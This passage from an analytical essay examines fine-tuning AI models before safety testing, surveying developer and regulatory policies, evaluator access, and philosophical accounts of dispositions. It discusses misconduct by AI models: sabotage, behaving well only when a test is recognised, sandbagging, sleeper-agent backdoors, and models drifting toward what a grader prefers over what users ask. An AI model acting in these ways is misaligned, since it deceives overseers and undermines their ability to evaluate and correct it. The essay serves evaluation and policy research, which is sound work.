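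*Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) used only supervised fine-tuning in its experiments. It says an important next question is whether alignment survives later reinforcement learning for capability, and whether midtraining or a technique called mixed replay would change the outcome. It also says that mixed replay may preserve a model's reasoning on general questions but leave it weaker on prompts related to the trait. The third step above therefore needs tasks that resemble the trait tests, since a higher score in mathematics doesn't prove that a model has become better at sabotage.

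### A revealed trait or a new one?

A model might sabotage its work in none of 100 test runs, then in 24 of 100 after training that makes it a much better programmer. Either the model was already inclined to sabotage its work but lacked the ability, or the training gave it the inclination.

A simple formula shows why the two are hard to tell apart. Let $c$ be the share of runs in which the model notices an opportunity for sabotage and is able to take it, and let $d$ be the share of those runs in which it does. The rate that the evaluator observes is

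$$r=c\times d$$

| | Able to sabotage ($c$) | Does so when able ($d$) | Observed rate ($r$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training, if the tendency was already there | 2% | 40% | 0.8% |
| Before training, if it was not | 2% | 1% | 0.02% |
| After training | 60% | 40% | 24% |

These figures are invented. If the tendency was already there, 100 runs of the released model would still show no sabotage 45% of the time, compared with 98% of the time if it wasn't, so a clean result is quite likely either way. In 1,000 runs, the evaluator would expect about eight cases of sabotage if the tendency was there, and would almost certainly see none or one if it wasn't. Running the released model many more times is tedious, but it may settle the matter without any training.

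The evaluator could also supply the missing ability without changing the weights, by giving the released model better tools, more time or a map of the network. If the model then commits sabotage, fine-tuning can't be the cause. The help has to be neutral, though, since a written plan for sabotage might suggest the idea.

Evaluators can also raise the same ability in several ways. If sabotage appears after supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and distillation alike, greater ability is a plausible common cause, whereas if it appears after only one, the training itself is the more likely cause. Results from Kini and colleagues give some support to each explanation. With neutral instructions, stereotyping rose after reinforcement learning and distillation but not after supervised fine-tuning, which suggests the training itself was responsible. With jailbreak prompts that named no particular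 group, it rose after all three, from under 2% to between about 7% and 11%, which better fits a common cause. Both inferences are uncertain because the starting models differed.

A control copy would also help, as it does in tests for hidden abilities, but it is harder to design for traits. The control needs a similar amount of training that leaves the relevant ability unchanged. Training it on correct solutions to problems the model can already solve would be safer than using faulty solutions to the other copy's programming tasks, because training on insecure code made GPT-4o broadly misaligned.

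The test can also miss a bad trait, because a more capable model may be better at recognising tests. If the trained model in the invented example identified 90% of its opportunities for sabotage as tests and behaved well in those, the observed sabotage rate would be 2.4%, although the rate in real use would still be 24%. An evaluator who saw only the 2.4% might conclude that the good behaviour had mostly survived.

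## Who requires these tests, and who can carry them out?

Almost all rules on fine-tuning a model before testing it are voluntary, and most concern dangerous capabilities, with little on refusals or honesty. Only the developer of a closed model can easily run such tests on it. Anyone with enough hardware can test an open-weight model, but usually only after its release, which is too late for the results to inform the decision to release it.

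### What developers promise

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) commits the company to estimating, before it deploys a model, how much an attacker could get out of it. Testers use the strongest settings, the best available tools and a version of the model that almost never refuses. The framework mentions fine-tuning only as an example of what they should add "if the weights will be released". It sets no budget for the attacker and refers only to whichever adversary the threat model describes, so the researchers in the gpt-oss study chose the attacker's seven-figure budget themselves.

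In the first version of the framework, from December 2023, OpenAI intended to test versions fine-tuned for each kind of misuse, even if it didn't plan to release the weights. Fortune (2025) reported that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, welcomed the 2025 update overall but criticised the company for no longer requiring safety tests of fine-tuned models. His criticism is fair for closed models, where the change would matter most if someone stole the weights or OpenAI let customers fine-tune the model. OpenAI partly covers fine-tuning by customers, because it reassesses a model when allowing fine-tuning would make the existing safety reports out of date.

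The company ordinarily requires no extra safety measures for a model that it fine-tunes, distils or compresses from one below the High level, unless there is reason to expect a significant rise in capability. This is sensible if the parent model really was below High, but any mistake in testing the parent carries over to every model derived from it.

OpenAI wrote a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet its legal duties in California and the EU. It covers risks such as a single incident that kills more than 50 people or does $1 billion of damage. The document contains no promise to fine-tune a model before testing it, but OpenAI does treat the result of any one-off elicitation attempt as a lower bound on a model's capabilities. It also commits to updating a model's EU safety report if further training materially changes what the model can do. OpenAI's explicit commitment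 on fine-tuning therefore appears only in the policy it wrote for itself. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that the company is preparing a new version of that policy.

The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, since replaced, was stricter. Testers had to assume that attackers might steal the weights, so they tested models without the usual safety training. At a minimum, they had to do basic fine-tuning to reduce refusals and improve the model's use of tools, and consider what a realistic attacker could gain from further fine-tuning. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund call the version that replaced it the most significant update to the policy so far.

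Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), now at version 3.4, relies on periodic Risk Reports and includes rules on who may review them and what access reviewers get. Since April 2026, Anthropic has let its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to be independent of the company's investors, request these reviews and approve the reviewers. Reviewing a company's report is useful, but it is different from fine-tuning the model and testing the result.

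Google DeepMind's first framework, from 2024, aimed to repeat tests after every three months of the company's own progress in fine-tuning. That schedule addresses what Google's later training might do, but does little to cover what an attacker's might do. The company published version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) in April 2026. A commentary, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, judges it an improvement that still relies on internal judgement with limited accountability to outsiders. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) similarly complains that frameworks across the industry sometimes lack numerical thresholds and genuinely independent audits.

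### European and American guidance

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, from July 2025, comes closer to a legal requirement. Signing it is voluntary, but a company can follow it to show that it meets its duties under the EU's AI Act. The code's safety chapter, which applies to the most capable models, commits signatories to state-of-the-art elicitation and lists fine-tuning as one technique. Their testers must match the skill of the people who might misuse the model. Safeguards must also withstand attacks, including fine-tuning, to a degree that suits how the company releases the model. The company still decides which attackers are relevant, which strongly affects how demanding the test is.

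In Europe, someone who modifies a model can take over the developer's duties. According to Tse and colleagues, a modifier becomes a provider after significantly changing the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a rough yardstick, the European Commission's guidelines treat a change as significant if the modification used more than a third of the computing power of the original training.

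The one-third threshold is very high for the changes that matter here. A third of the training of gpt-oss-120b would be about 700,000 hours on an H100 chip. Removing a model's refusals takes a tiny fraction of that, and restoring the missing virus data in the protein models took less than half a percent of their pre-training compute. So a person who removes a model's safeguards, or a company that weakens them by accident, would almost never become its provider under this threshold. Whether anyone tests for these changes depends on the original developer.

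In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has published voluntary draft guidance called *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*. NIST advises developers to test against the attackers they expect and to consider that people who have a model's weights can remove its safeguards, but it doesn't specify how strong the attacker should be.

### The Californian bill that counted later modifications

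California nearly made this kind of testing a legal duty. Its legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it the next month. The bill would have applied to models that took more than $10^{26}$ operations and $100 million to train. Developers would have had to take reasonable care to prevent critical harms, such as mass-casualty attacks, from these models and their "derivatives", including copies that other people had fine-tuned. They would also have had to explain in a written protocol how their tests assessed the risks of modifications made after training.

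The duty had an upper limit, because someone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least $3\times10^{25}$ operations, at a cost of more than $10 million, would have become the responsible developer of the result. That amount of computing is 30% of the threshold for a covered model, close to the EU's later figure of a third. Under the bill, smaller modifications would have remained the original developer's responsibility, whereas the European guidelines mostly make nobody in particular responsible for them.

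Critics disliked this feature. Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, argued that developers can't predict every use of their models and that the bill would punish them for what others did. Andrew Ng, another AI researcher, compared a model to an electric motor, which one customer may put in a blender and another in a bomb. Developers of open models worried that they would have to be able to shut down copies they no longer controlled, so legislators amended the bill to limit the shutdown duty to copies under the developer's control. But Newsom said he vetoed the bill mainly because it singled out models by size and cost, regardless of whether anyone used them in risky settings.

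The objection that developers can't foresee misuse is a good one against a duty to prevent all harm, but much weaker against a duty to test. The developer of a popular open-weight model can be nearly certain that someone will remove its refusals, even though nobody can foresee everything a buyer will do with a motor, and can find out beforehand what the model does without them. What an attacker could teach the model with private data is harder to predict. A law could reasonably require developers to test the model with its refusals removed, while requiring only a stated budget for tests of what an attacker could teach it.

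California's later law, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025, drops the idea that developers are responsible for testing what strangers might do by fine-tuning their models. Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it, but they choose most of its contents. The law does count a developer's own fine-tuning toward the computing power used to make a model.

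### A "necessary step" for open weights

Among these texts, Tse and colleagues' November 2026 framework takes the clearest position. Written jointly by the Chinese developer Z.AI and the social enterprise Concordia AI, it calls worst-case tests under adversarial fine-tuning "a necessary step for open-weight release". Tse and colleagues want developers to consider the full range of versions that other people might make by fine-tuning a model, pruning it (deleting weights), merging it with other models or inserting backdoors. They also want auditors to have full access to the model's weights and internal states.

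Under a framework that ties release decisions to these tests, a model belongs in the green zone, where full release is acceptable, only if the remaining risk is broadly acceptable for both the original and maliciously fine-tuned versions. Models in the yellow zone get a staged or restricted release, and a model that crosses a red line stays unreleased until the developer has evaluated it again. Developers should also repeat the affected tests after any material change to the model's training data, training methods, tools or form of release.

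The framework has no legal force, and it doesn't specify how many attacks to try, how much money to spend on them or what score is too high, which are the things a tester would most need to know. Tse and colleagues prefer a holistic judgement to a separate test for each factor. They also write that simulated tampering gives "tighter upper bounds" on the worst case. This is too optimistic, because although a tampering test may well elicit more than users could with prompts, a better-funded attacker can still elicit more than the test did.

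| Text | Status | Fine-tuning before testing | Attacker assumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2025 framework | Company policy | An example of what to do if the weights will be released | Whoever the threat model describes |
| Anthropic, May 2025 policy | Company policy, since replaced | Required at a basic level | A realistic attacker, who may have stolen the weights |
| EU code of practice | Voluntary, linked to a law | Listed as an elicitation technique | The likely misusers in each scenario |
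| NIST draft | Voluntary guidance | Advised where relevant | Whoever the developer expects |
| SB 1047 | Vetoed | Tests had to address later modifications | No fixed level |
| Tse and colleagues | Voluntary framework | "Necessary" for frontier open-weight models | Up to an organisation with a developer's resources |

Practice has lagged well behind the framework. Casper and colleagues examined the documentation of ten widely downloaded open-weight language models released in 2025, each from a different organisation. Only OpenAI reported tampering tests, for gpt-oss. Six of the ten organisations mentioned curating training data for safety, but none described training against tampering or a staged release. The documentation for Z.AI's GLM-4.5 covered none of the five categories they checked. They also found no reports of tampering tests for the image and video models they examined, although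 people commonly use several of these to make deepfakes. Casper and colleagues point out that developers may have run tests without reporting them. The Inkling tests came later, so gpt-oss is no longer the only example.

Companies also have limited incentives to build robust safeguards for open models, Casper and colleagues note, and without common tests a developer can make a superficial safeguard look good. In their research agenda, they therefore ask which attacks testers need and which are redundant. Most published tests use fine-tuning, and researchers have hardly tried other kinds of tampering on models trained to resist tampering. Casper and colleagues also ask how anyone could test thousands of derivatives on a site such as Hugging Face, given that each attack takes computing power and new models arrive constantly.

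### Who gets to train a closed model?

Outsiders who want to test a closed model need the company's permission, and permission to train it is rare. In the sandbagging game described in "Can fine-tuning reveal an ability that a model hides?", the blue team did not become confident that one of the models was sandbagging until the second phase, when the team could fine-tune the models. An evaluator who can only send prompts is limited to what the blue team could do in the first phase.

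In late 2026, companies began to offer outside evaluators a little more access. Anthropic pledged to give independent evaluators the same access as employees, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, then promised to do so too (Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*). In November, OpenAI announced a first phase of assessments with four organisations (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*). Apollo Research says it will send six people for four months to study whether models try to subvert their developer's control (*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). Transluce describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own alignment tests (*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*). METR will look for misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run, and Goodfire will study the models' internal workings.

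OpenAI's list of resources, as Mowshowitz quotes it, includes model checkpoints (copies saved during training), source code, training data and monitoring systems, but not fine-tuning. Apollo will also get "the tools and compute needed to conduct independent testing", which might include fine-tuning. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) calls the pilot much more restrictive than the access Altman promised. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that by early December Apollo was saying OpenAI had narrowed the work, perhaps too much for Apollo to reach a definite finding.

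Checkpoints may still be very useful for studying dispositions. Evaluators who can test the same model at several points during training can see whether it stayed honest as it became more capable, without training anything themselves. Apollo reports that in its earlier joint work with OpenAI, as reinforcement learning went on, models could increasingly favour what the grader preferred over what users asked for. This is direct evidence on a question that the published capability experiments mostly leave open, and only someone with access to the intermediate models could have obtained it.

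Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives further reasons to test models before the final version. Some of the worst risks may arise while a company is using a model internally, long before release, and many depend on the company's monitoring as much as on the model. These are reasons to give evaluators broad access in general, but an evaluator could have all of that access and still not know how the model would behave after an attacker had trained it.

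### Why developers limit access

Security is the most serious reason to limit outsiders' access. Under its governance framework, OpenAI lets only authorised people access the parameters of unreleased models, limits how fast they can use that access and monitors what they do. Every outsider with deeper access is another person a thief could bribe or hack. Limiting access also protects trade secrets. Apollo agreed that OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information from its reports, including evidence behind its conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can say how the removals affect what readers can judge.

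Security is a strong reason not to hand over a model's weights, but a weaker reason to refuse fine-tuning on the company's own machines. Some developers already sell fine-tuning to customers, who never see the weights. An evaluator could in principle use the same service, but a company that screens for harmful training data would probably reject the data that a malicious fine-tuning test needs, and might close the evaluator's account. Casper and colleagues describe a similar obstacle for open models, where some major developers don't consistently offer a legal "safe harbour" (a promise not to act against people who test in good faith), and some put up legal or technical barriers to such testing.

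As a workable compromise, the evaluator could choose the data and settings, the company could run the training, and the evaluator could then query the modified model through a monitored connection. The evaluator would have to trust that the company trained the model as instructed, but could partly check this by hiding a few invented facts in the training data and asking the model about them. Correct answers would show that the company had used the data, though it might still have trained the model less intensively than the evaluator asked.

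### Time, money and custody

A thorough test of one model takes many training runs. TamperBench used nine attacks with 40 trials each, or 360 runs. Suppose each run on a large model takes six hours on a cluster of chips and costs $2,000 (both figures are invented). All 360 runs would then cost $720,000 and take 90 days on one cluster. METR's recommendations on gpt-oss had to fit into 14 business days, or about 20 calendar days, so a full search in that time would need five clusters at once. Evaluators can save money by screening every version with a cheap automatic test and giving only the worst few to human experts, but the cheap test may miss one of the worst versions.

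Researchers can fine-tune open-weight models without the developer's permission, but the work is still expensive. Tse and colleagues note that running and fine-tuning the largest ones takes substantial computing power and expertise, so few universities or small non-profits could repeat the gpt-oss study on a leading model today.

If the test succeeds, the evaluator has a model that is more dangerous than the one the developer released. Tse and colleagues warn that a single malicious modification can reach a large number of users once someone shares it. The modification can also be a very small file. A LoRA adaptation of GPT-3, for example, took up 35 megabytes. Someone who stole an adaptation of an open-weight model could download the original weights for free, whereas a stolen adaptation of a closed model would be useless without the weights it modifies. Evaluators therefore need to guard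 modified versions of open-weight models most carefully, and these are also the models that outsiders can test most freely.

Evaluators can delete the modified model after the test, but then nobody can check the result without repeating the attack. Keeping the training data and settings would make the attack easier to repeat, but anyone who obtained them could use them to make the model again. A government institute or the developer could protect this material the way OpenAI says it protects its unreleased weights, with encryption, detailed logs and a rule that several people must approve any access. A small evaluator may not be able to afford that, and it might be better off leaving the modified model on the developer's servers and keeping only the scores.

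## Should a claim about a model's dispositions say what modification it survives?

A model can be honest even if $20 of fine-tuning would make it dishonest. A developer who claims that a model is honest should therefore say what modification the honesty survives if people will rely on that claim for modified versions of the model. If nobody will modify the model, the developer need only say that it tested the model as released.

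Philosophers have long argued about what it means to have a disposition, a standing tendency to behave in a certain way under certain conditions. Since the 1990s, much of that argument has been about a problem that fine-tuning tests also have, which is that the test changes what it is supposed to measure.

### When the test changes the result

A glass may be fragile for years without breaking, so its fragility can't consist in anything it has done. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap tried to define such words through tests: if something is put in water, it is soluble if and only if it dissolves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) points out that this rule doesn't determine whether something that is never put in water is soluble. A similar rule for AI safety would cover only the situations evaluators had already tried, and people mostly want to know about the situations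 they hadn't.

Later philosophers defined a disposition by what would happen. David Lewis states this "simple conditional analysis" in *Finkish Dispositions* (1997): a thing is disposed to give response $r$ to stimulus $s$ if and only if it would give $r$ if it underwent $s$. A sugar lump in a dry bowl is soluble because it would dissolve if someone dropped it into tea. Most people probably understand safety findings the same way, so that a model counts as honest if it would tell the truth when a user asked it something.

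C. B. Martin's counterexample circulated by word of mouth for decades before he published it in 1994, as Hájek recounts in *Minkish dispositions*. Martin imagined a dead wire attached to a machine called an electro-fink, which instantly makes the wire live when a conductor touches it, but only for as long as the contact lasts. Current would therefore flow if a conductor touched the wire, even though the wire is dead whenever nothing touches it. The machine can also work in reverse, making a live wire dead at the moment of contact. Philosophers now use "fink" for anything that adds or removes a disposition in response to that disposition's trigger.

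*Dispositions, Rules, and Finks* (Handfield and Bird, 2007) gives an everyday example of a fink. A fire is disposed to burn a house down if it gets too hot, but the house has a heat detector and a sprinkler that would put the fire out at that point. The fire is dangerous until then, even though it would never have destroyed the house.

These philosophers were writing about glasses, wires and people. *Extended Intelligence* (2022) has since used the literature on finks to analyse intelligence, but the comparisons with fine-tuning below apply the idea in a new way and don't carry the philosophers' authority.

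Unlike prompting, fine-tuning changes a model's weights. Suppose that an evaluator trains an honest model on 500 examples of deception and finds that it now lies. The released model had no tendency to lie, even though it would lie if someone tested it this way, because the training created the tendency that the test then measured.

Fine-tuning can also remove the disposition it is meant to test. When evaluators train a sandbagging model on correct answers, they may recover the hidden ability and remove the tendency to underperform in the same run. That would help explain why the blue team in the sandbagging game found it easier to restore a model's scores than to prove deception.

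### Lewis's repair

Lewis argued that a disposition has a causal basis, a property of the thing itself that would join with the stimulus to cause the response. In a glass, this might be the way its molecules bond. To find out whether something has a disposition, Lewis asks what would happen if the stimulus occurred and the thing kept that property long enough for the response to follow.

In full, $x$ is disposed at time $t$ to give response $r$ to stimulus $s$ if and only if $x$ has some intrinsic property $B$ at $t$ for which the following holds: if $x$ underwent $s$ at $t$ and kept $B$ until some later time $t'$, then $s$ and $B$ together would cause $r$, and nothing else about $x$ would have to contribute. An intrinsic property belongs to the thing and not to its surroundings.

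A household circuit breaker illustrates the repair. A wire behind a very fast breaker would never kill anyone, because the breaker would cut off the current too soon. The wire is still live, since it would deliver a fatal current if it stayed as it is now.

Lewis supports the repair with an example in which a sorcerer has resolved to protect a fragile glass by changing it the instant anything strikes it. The glass is an exact duplicate of others from the same production line. Those are fragile, and the sorcerer hasn't yet changed this one, so it must be fragile too. Evaluators of AI models can make a real duplicate by copying the weights. They can fine-tune one copy and keep the other, so the released model never changes. They then have to decide what the modified copy's behaviour shows about the original.

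Lewis added the last part of his definition to deal with a glass that has half of what it takes to break and would gain the other half when struck. The half it already has would help cause the breaking, but the glass isn't fragile yet. A released model that lies after fine-tuning is often like this glass. It already has the knowledge of language and people that it will use to lie, and the training supplies the tendency to use this knowledge for deceit. On Lewis's definition, the released model has part of a basis for lying but is not disposed to lie.

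A model with a backdoor, by contrast, is already disposed to misbehave, because the entire basis for that disposition is in its weights before anyone types the trigger. Whether fine-tuning reveals a disposition or creates one therefore depends on how much of the basis was there beforehand. Lewis's definition makes the question precise but doesn't provide a way to find the basis among billions of weights, so evaluators still need control models and repeated tests.

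### Masks, and what the claim is about

A mask blocks a disposition without removing it. The usual example is a glass in packing material, which stays fragile even though a blow wouldn't break it. A company that filters a model's answers on its own servers masks whatever the model would otherwise produce.

Refusals are harder to classify because developers train them into the weights. Handfield and Bird compare two people who both drink milk without discomfort. Joon is lactose intolerant and adds lactase to his milk, while Jim's body makes its own. Joon has a masked intolerance, but nobody would say that Jim does. Handfield and Bird conclude that a built-in mask or fink removes the disposition. If they are right, a model trained to refuse to help with weapons is not disposed to help, but a model restrained only by an outside filter is still disposed to help.

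Other philosophers disagree. Lauren Ashwell argues that anyone who accepts finks and masks should accept built-in ones, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists Bird among the later critics of the view he defended with Handfield. If these critics are right, a model that refuses may have been disposed to help all along, with fine-tuning only removing the mask.

The writers of a safety report can mostly avoid this dispute by stating the conditions under which their claim holds. Lewis suspects that the choice between describing a mask and including its absence in the conditions may be just "book-keeping". Someone can call arsenic a poison that an antidote masks, or a substance that kills people who swallow it without the antidote, and either description is an equally good warning.

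The report also has to specify what has the disposition. Handfield and Bird describe a uranium pile large enough to melt down, with a fail-safe that drops moderating rods into it if radiation rises. The uranium alone is disposed to melt down, but the combination of uranium, rods and fail-safe is not. An AI developer can likewise make a claim about the weights alone, the weights with their filters, or the whole service, including the staff who cut off abusive users. Publishing the weights gives people the model without the developer's filters or staff, like uranium without the fail-safe.

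### Dispositions to acquire other dispositions

In *The Mind and Its Place in Nature* (1925), C. D. Broad describes a ring of springy steel wire that returns to a circle when someone squeezes it and lets go. Heating and cooling the ring in a certain way destroys this springiness, and it then keeps any shape that someone presses it into. Broad calls the springiness a first-order characteristic and the tendency to lose it after heating a second-order one. The ring has this second-order tendency even if nobody ever heats it.

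Broad finds the same pattern in people. A good-tempered man may become bad-tempered after a head wound. A baby can't talk but has the power to acquire the power to talk. Aristotle drew a similar distinction in *On the Soul* between a person who has the capacity for knowledge and one who already knows grammar.

A fine-tuning test most directly measures a model's second-order dispositions, which are its tendencies to gain or lose other dispositions. Refusing is a first-order disposition. If a released model would stop refusing after training on ten examples, that is a second-order disposition, and the model has it before anyone trains it. Two models that refuse equally often can have the same first-order disposition but very different second-order ones.

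Neither fact replaces the other. A manufacturer buying springs for furnaces has to know how they behave at 600 degrees, while one buying them for ballpoint pens has little reason to ask.

### An argument for stating robustness

The case for including robustness in a claim about a model's dispositions rests on three premises:

1. People rely on claims about a released model when they use, sell or regulate modified versions of it.
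2. If slight training removes a trait, the trait gives weak grounds for predicting what even the unmodified model will do in untested situations.
3. A safety claim should include the information that people need in order to rely on it, if testers can get that information at a reasonable cost.

The conclusion is that a claim about a disposition should include how much modification the disposition survives. The third premise is necessary, and it could support the conclusion when combined with either of the other two.

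The premise about reliance is clearly true of popular open-weight models, which people have fine-tuned thousands of times, and of closed models whose developers sell fine-tuning. It is false of closed models that customers can only use as they are. Even where the premise is true, it supports a narrower conclusion than it may seem to, because people need to know about different modifications. A hospital that trains a model on its own records needs to know whether the model stays honest after that kind of training. Knowing that 500 examples of deception would make the model dishonest is of little use to the hospital, though it might be useful to a regulator worried about malicious users. A useful statement therefore has to name the kind of modification as well as the amount.

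The premise about prediction would apply even to closed models, so how widely the argument applies depends on it. Some evidence supports the premise. Refusals that depend on the first few words of an answer are easy to train away, and they also fail when someone supplies a different opening, so the same weakness shows up in both tests. Che and colleagues also found that tampering attacks slightly improved their predictions of how well other prompt attacks would work.

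A trait can be easy to change and still be dependable. A model that always answers in English might switch to French after training on a few examples, but it will reliably use English as long as nobody retrains it. Conversely, the backdoors in *Sleeper Agents* survived safety training even though they affected behaviour only when the trigger appeared.

How much a retest should change a prediction depends on how closely durability and reliability go together. In an invented example, half of the models that pass an honesty test have a deep form of honesty and half a shallow one. Deep honesty holds in 95% of new situations and survives slight training 80% of the time. For shallow honesty, the figures are 70% and 30%. Before any fine-tuning, the best estimate is that a model will be honest in 82.5% of new situations. If its honesty survives the training, the chance that it is deep is

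$$\frac{0.5\times0.8}{0.5\times0.8+0.5\times0.3}\approx 73\%$$

The estimate for new situations rises to about 88% if the model's honesty survives the training and falls to about 76% if it doesn't. That difference is useful, but it depends entirely on the assumption that deep honesty survives training more often than shallow honesty. If both survived equally often, the retest would leave the estimate at 82.5%. Researchers have some evidence of such a link for refusals and suppressed knowledge but almost none for honesty, so the assumption is plausible but unproven.

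The premise about disclosure depends on what counts as a reasonable cost. A full search for the worst modified version can take hundreds of training runs, which a small developer can't afford. But the least demanding version of the duty requires no further testing, because any developer can write "we tested this model only as released".

### Enough training can make a model do anything

Fine-tuning can change every weight in a model, so an attacker with unlimited data and computing power could turn it into any other model of the same design. No trait survives that, so "honest under any modification" is false of every model and can't help anyone choose between them. In the worst-case formula in "Why change a model before testing it?", an unlimited budget would give nearly every model of one design the same score. Adding a limit on the modification may not seem to solve the problem, since the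 developer chooses the limit and can pick one that its model happens to pass.

A model that begins to lie after fine-tuning on 10 examples differs from one that begins to lie after 10,000, even though both would do so eventually. Tomas (1951), in *Broad on "Supreme Dispositions"*, gives a comparable case from chemistry. If making silk from coal tar takes $n$ steps, the first-order dispositions of silk are dispositions of order $1+n$ in coal tar. Nobody would call coal tar silky for that reason, but the number of steps is a real fact about it, just as the number of examples is a real fact about the model.

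Reporting the point where the trait failed, instead of a limit it passed, addresses the worry about convenient limits. The resources worth giving an attack also have a rough ceiling, because an attack that needs as many as training another model from scratch shows very little about this one, even if it succeeds. *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (2023) uses a similar ceiling, counting a pre-trained model's ability as relevant to a new task only if fine-tuning can adapt the ability to that task with far less data than pre-training used.

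The objection still rules out claims like "our model's honesty is robust" that don't say how much training the honesty survives. No property of a model determines where slight training ends and heavy training begins, so such a claim has no definite meaning.

### Honest until brainwashed

Most people would probably break under months of skilled brainwashing, but we don't conclude that nobody is honest. We call a woman honest because of how she acts and why. If a cult later turned her into a liar, we would say that it had destroyed her honesty, not that she had never had any. Broad likewise holds that the good-tempered man really was good-tempered before his head wound. Lewis's repair also supports this judgement, because the woman has the basis of honesty now and the brainwashing would work by removing it.

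This objection works against defining honesty as something that resists all later training, but durability still matters. A sensible employer would not put an honest employee in charge of the accounts if one conversation with a persuasive friend could make him dishonest.

The comparison with the employee is imperfect, though. Persuasive friends are part of ordinary life, so his failure is direct evidence of how he acts in ordinary situations. The closest counterpart for a model would be a long conversation with a manipulative user, which doesn't change the weights. Fine-tuning changes them directly, without going through the model's reasoning, so it is more like the head wound. A failure after fine-tuning therefore counts against a model's present honesty only if models that fail this way also tend to fail in conversation, which is the unproven premise about prediction.

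Brainwashing a person is also rarer than retraining a model. Brainwashing is slow and illegal, and it affects one person at a time, while anyone with an open-weight model can retrain a copy in an afternoon and share it with thousands of people. Even someone who accepts that the released model is honest therefore has good reason to ask how long its copies will stay honest.

### A different model?

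A model's behaviour comes from its weights, so a model with modified weights may be a different model, and its lies would then not be evidence about the original. This objection is stronger for AI models than for people, because a modified model and the original can run side by side and answer the same question differently, while a brainwashed woman doesn't exist alongside her earlier self.

Broad offers a partial reply. He thought that a thing can lose its lower-order characteristics and still be the same thing if its higher-order ones stay the same, especially if the change is reversible. Low-rank adaptation often fits this description, since the user can remove the added file. Full fine-tuning fits it less well unless someone has kept the original model.

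A better reply is that the argument doesn't require the two models to be the same. Flammability is a fact about wood even though the ash left after burning is not wood, and people want to know it before they build a house. Likewise, if fine-tuning the released model on fifty examples makes it lie, that is a fact about the released model, even if the result counts as a different model.

The objection does justify a reporting rule. A developer shouldn't present the modified model's answers as ones the released model is disposed to write. For example, "Model X recommended poisoning a colleague" is misleading if only a maliciously fine-tuned copy did so.

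### Weights that nobody can reach

A developer that keeps a model on secure servers and lets nobody fine-tune it has little reason to test how well the model's honesty survives malicious training. The test would cost money and produce a dangerous copy of the model, even though an attacker may never get the chance to train it.

This objection is partly right. For a model like this, the premise about reliance fails, and the premise about prediction is too uncertain to justify an expensive test. But the developer should still state that its claim depends on the weights staying secret and unmodified. Someone may steal the weights, or the developer may start selling fine-tuning next year. It may also train the model further itself and quote the old results for the new version.

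Lewis describes Willie, a weakling and a pacifist who is dangerous to mess with because he has a very big brother. Lewis says the disposition that protects Willie belongs to the brother. Likewise, if a closed model is safe only because of the safeguards around it, we should attribute its safety to those safeguards, so that people know what they would lose without them.

### Where robustness belongs

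Given these objections, one could still treat a disposition's robustness as part of the disposition itself, as a separate finding about it, or as something that matters only for claims about deployment.

The view that a model is honest only if its honesty would survive some modification has a respectable basis, because philosophers have found that dispositions come in degrees. Manley and Wasserman (2008), in *On linking dispositions and conditionals*, discuss things with an Achilles' heel, such as a solid block that would shatter only if hit on one particular spot. The block isn't fragile, even though it can be broken. They propose that a thing is disposed to respond in a certain way if it would do so in a suitable proportion of the relevant cases. Someone could include modified versions of a model among those cases and call the model more honest if it told the truth in more of them.

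AI researchers already include some stability in their definitions of a capability. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) counts a capability as present only if it survives small changes to the wording of questions and prompts. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) defines a capability as a stable pattern over groups of similar test conditions. But both definitions cover changes to the tests, not to the model. *The Master Key Hypothesis* also treats a capability as absent if a model needs training to acquire it, which suggests that training marks the limit of what a model already has.

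The proportion of modified versions that keep a trait also depends on which modifications the evaluator samples. If a trait survives all harmless training and no malicious training, an evaluator who samples nine harmless runs for every malicious one will report 90%, while one who samples equal numbers will report 50%. If the modification budget is set in dollars, a cheaper training method would make existing models count as less honest, even though none of them had changed. Rewriting a model's weights in an equivalent form, as Rosati and colleagues did, could also make it count as less honest without changing any of its answers.

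**Robustness as a separate finding.** Broad's distinction avoids these problems. Honesty is a first-order disposition, and the tendency to lose it under certain training is a second-order one. An evaluator can report both, and can use the second as evidence about the first where experiments support the link, though readers may not know how much weight to give that evidence, especially for honesty. People who plan to modify the model need the second-order finding even if it predicts nothing about the unmodified model.

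A report could mention robustness to modification only in claims about what will happen after a model's release, and leave it out of claims about what the model is like. Lewis's discussion of HIV helps to explain the appeal. People rightly call HIV lethal, although it kills indirectly, by disabling the body's defences against other infections. But a dish isn't really fragile if it breaks only because a man who hates such dishes hears someone tap it and tears it apart. "Dangerous to release" is like "lethal", because victims suffer the same harm whether it comes from the released model or from a copy that a stranger modified. "Dishonest" is more like "fragile", which would suggest that a model isn't dishonest merely because a stranger could modify it to lie.

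The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes a proposal by Sungho Choi that could support this position. Choi defines fragility as breaking under conditions that are ordinary for people who use the word. Retraining is ordinary for a popular open-weight model but not for a well-guarded closed one. However, Choi's conditions lie outside the object, whereas fine-tuning changes the model itself, so the proposal would need to be extended to cover it.

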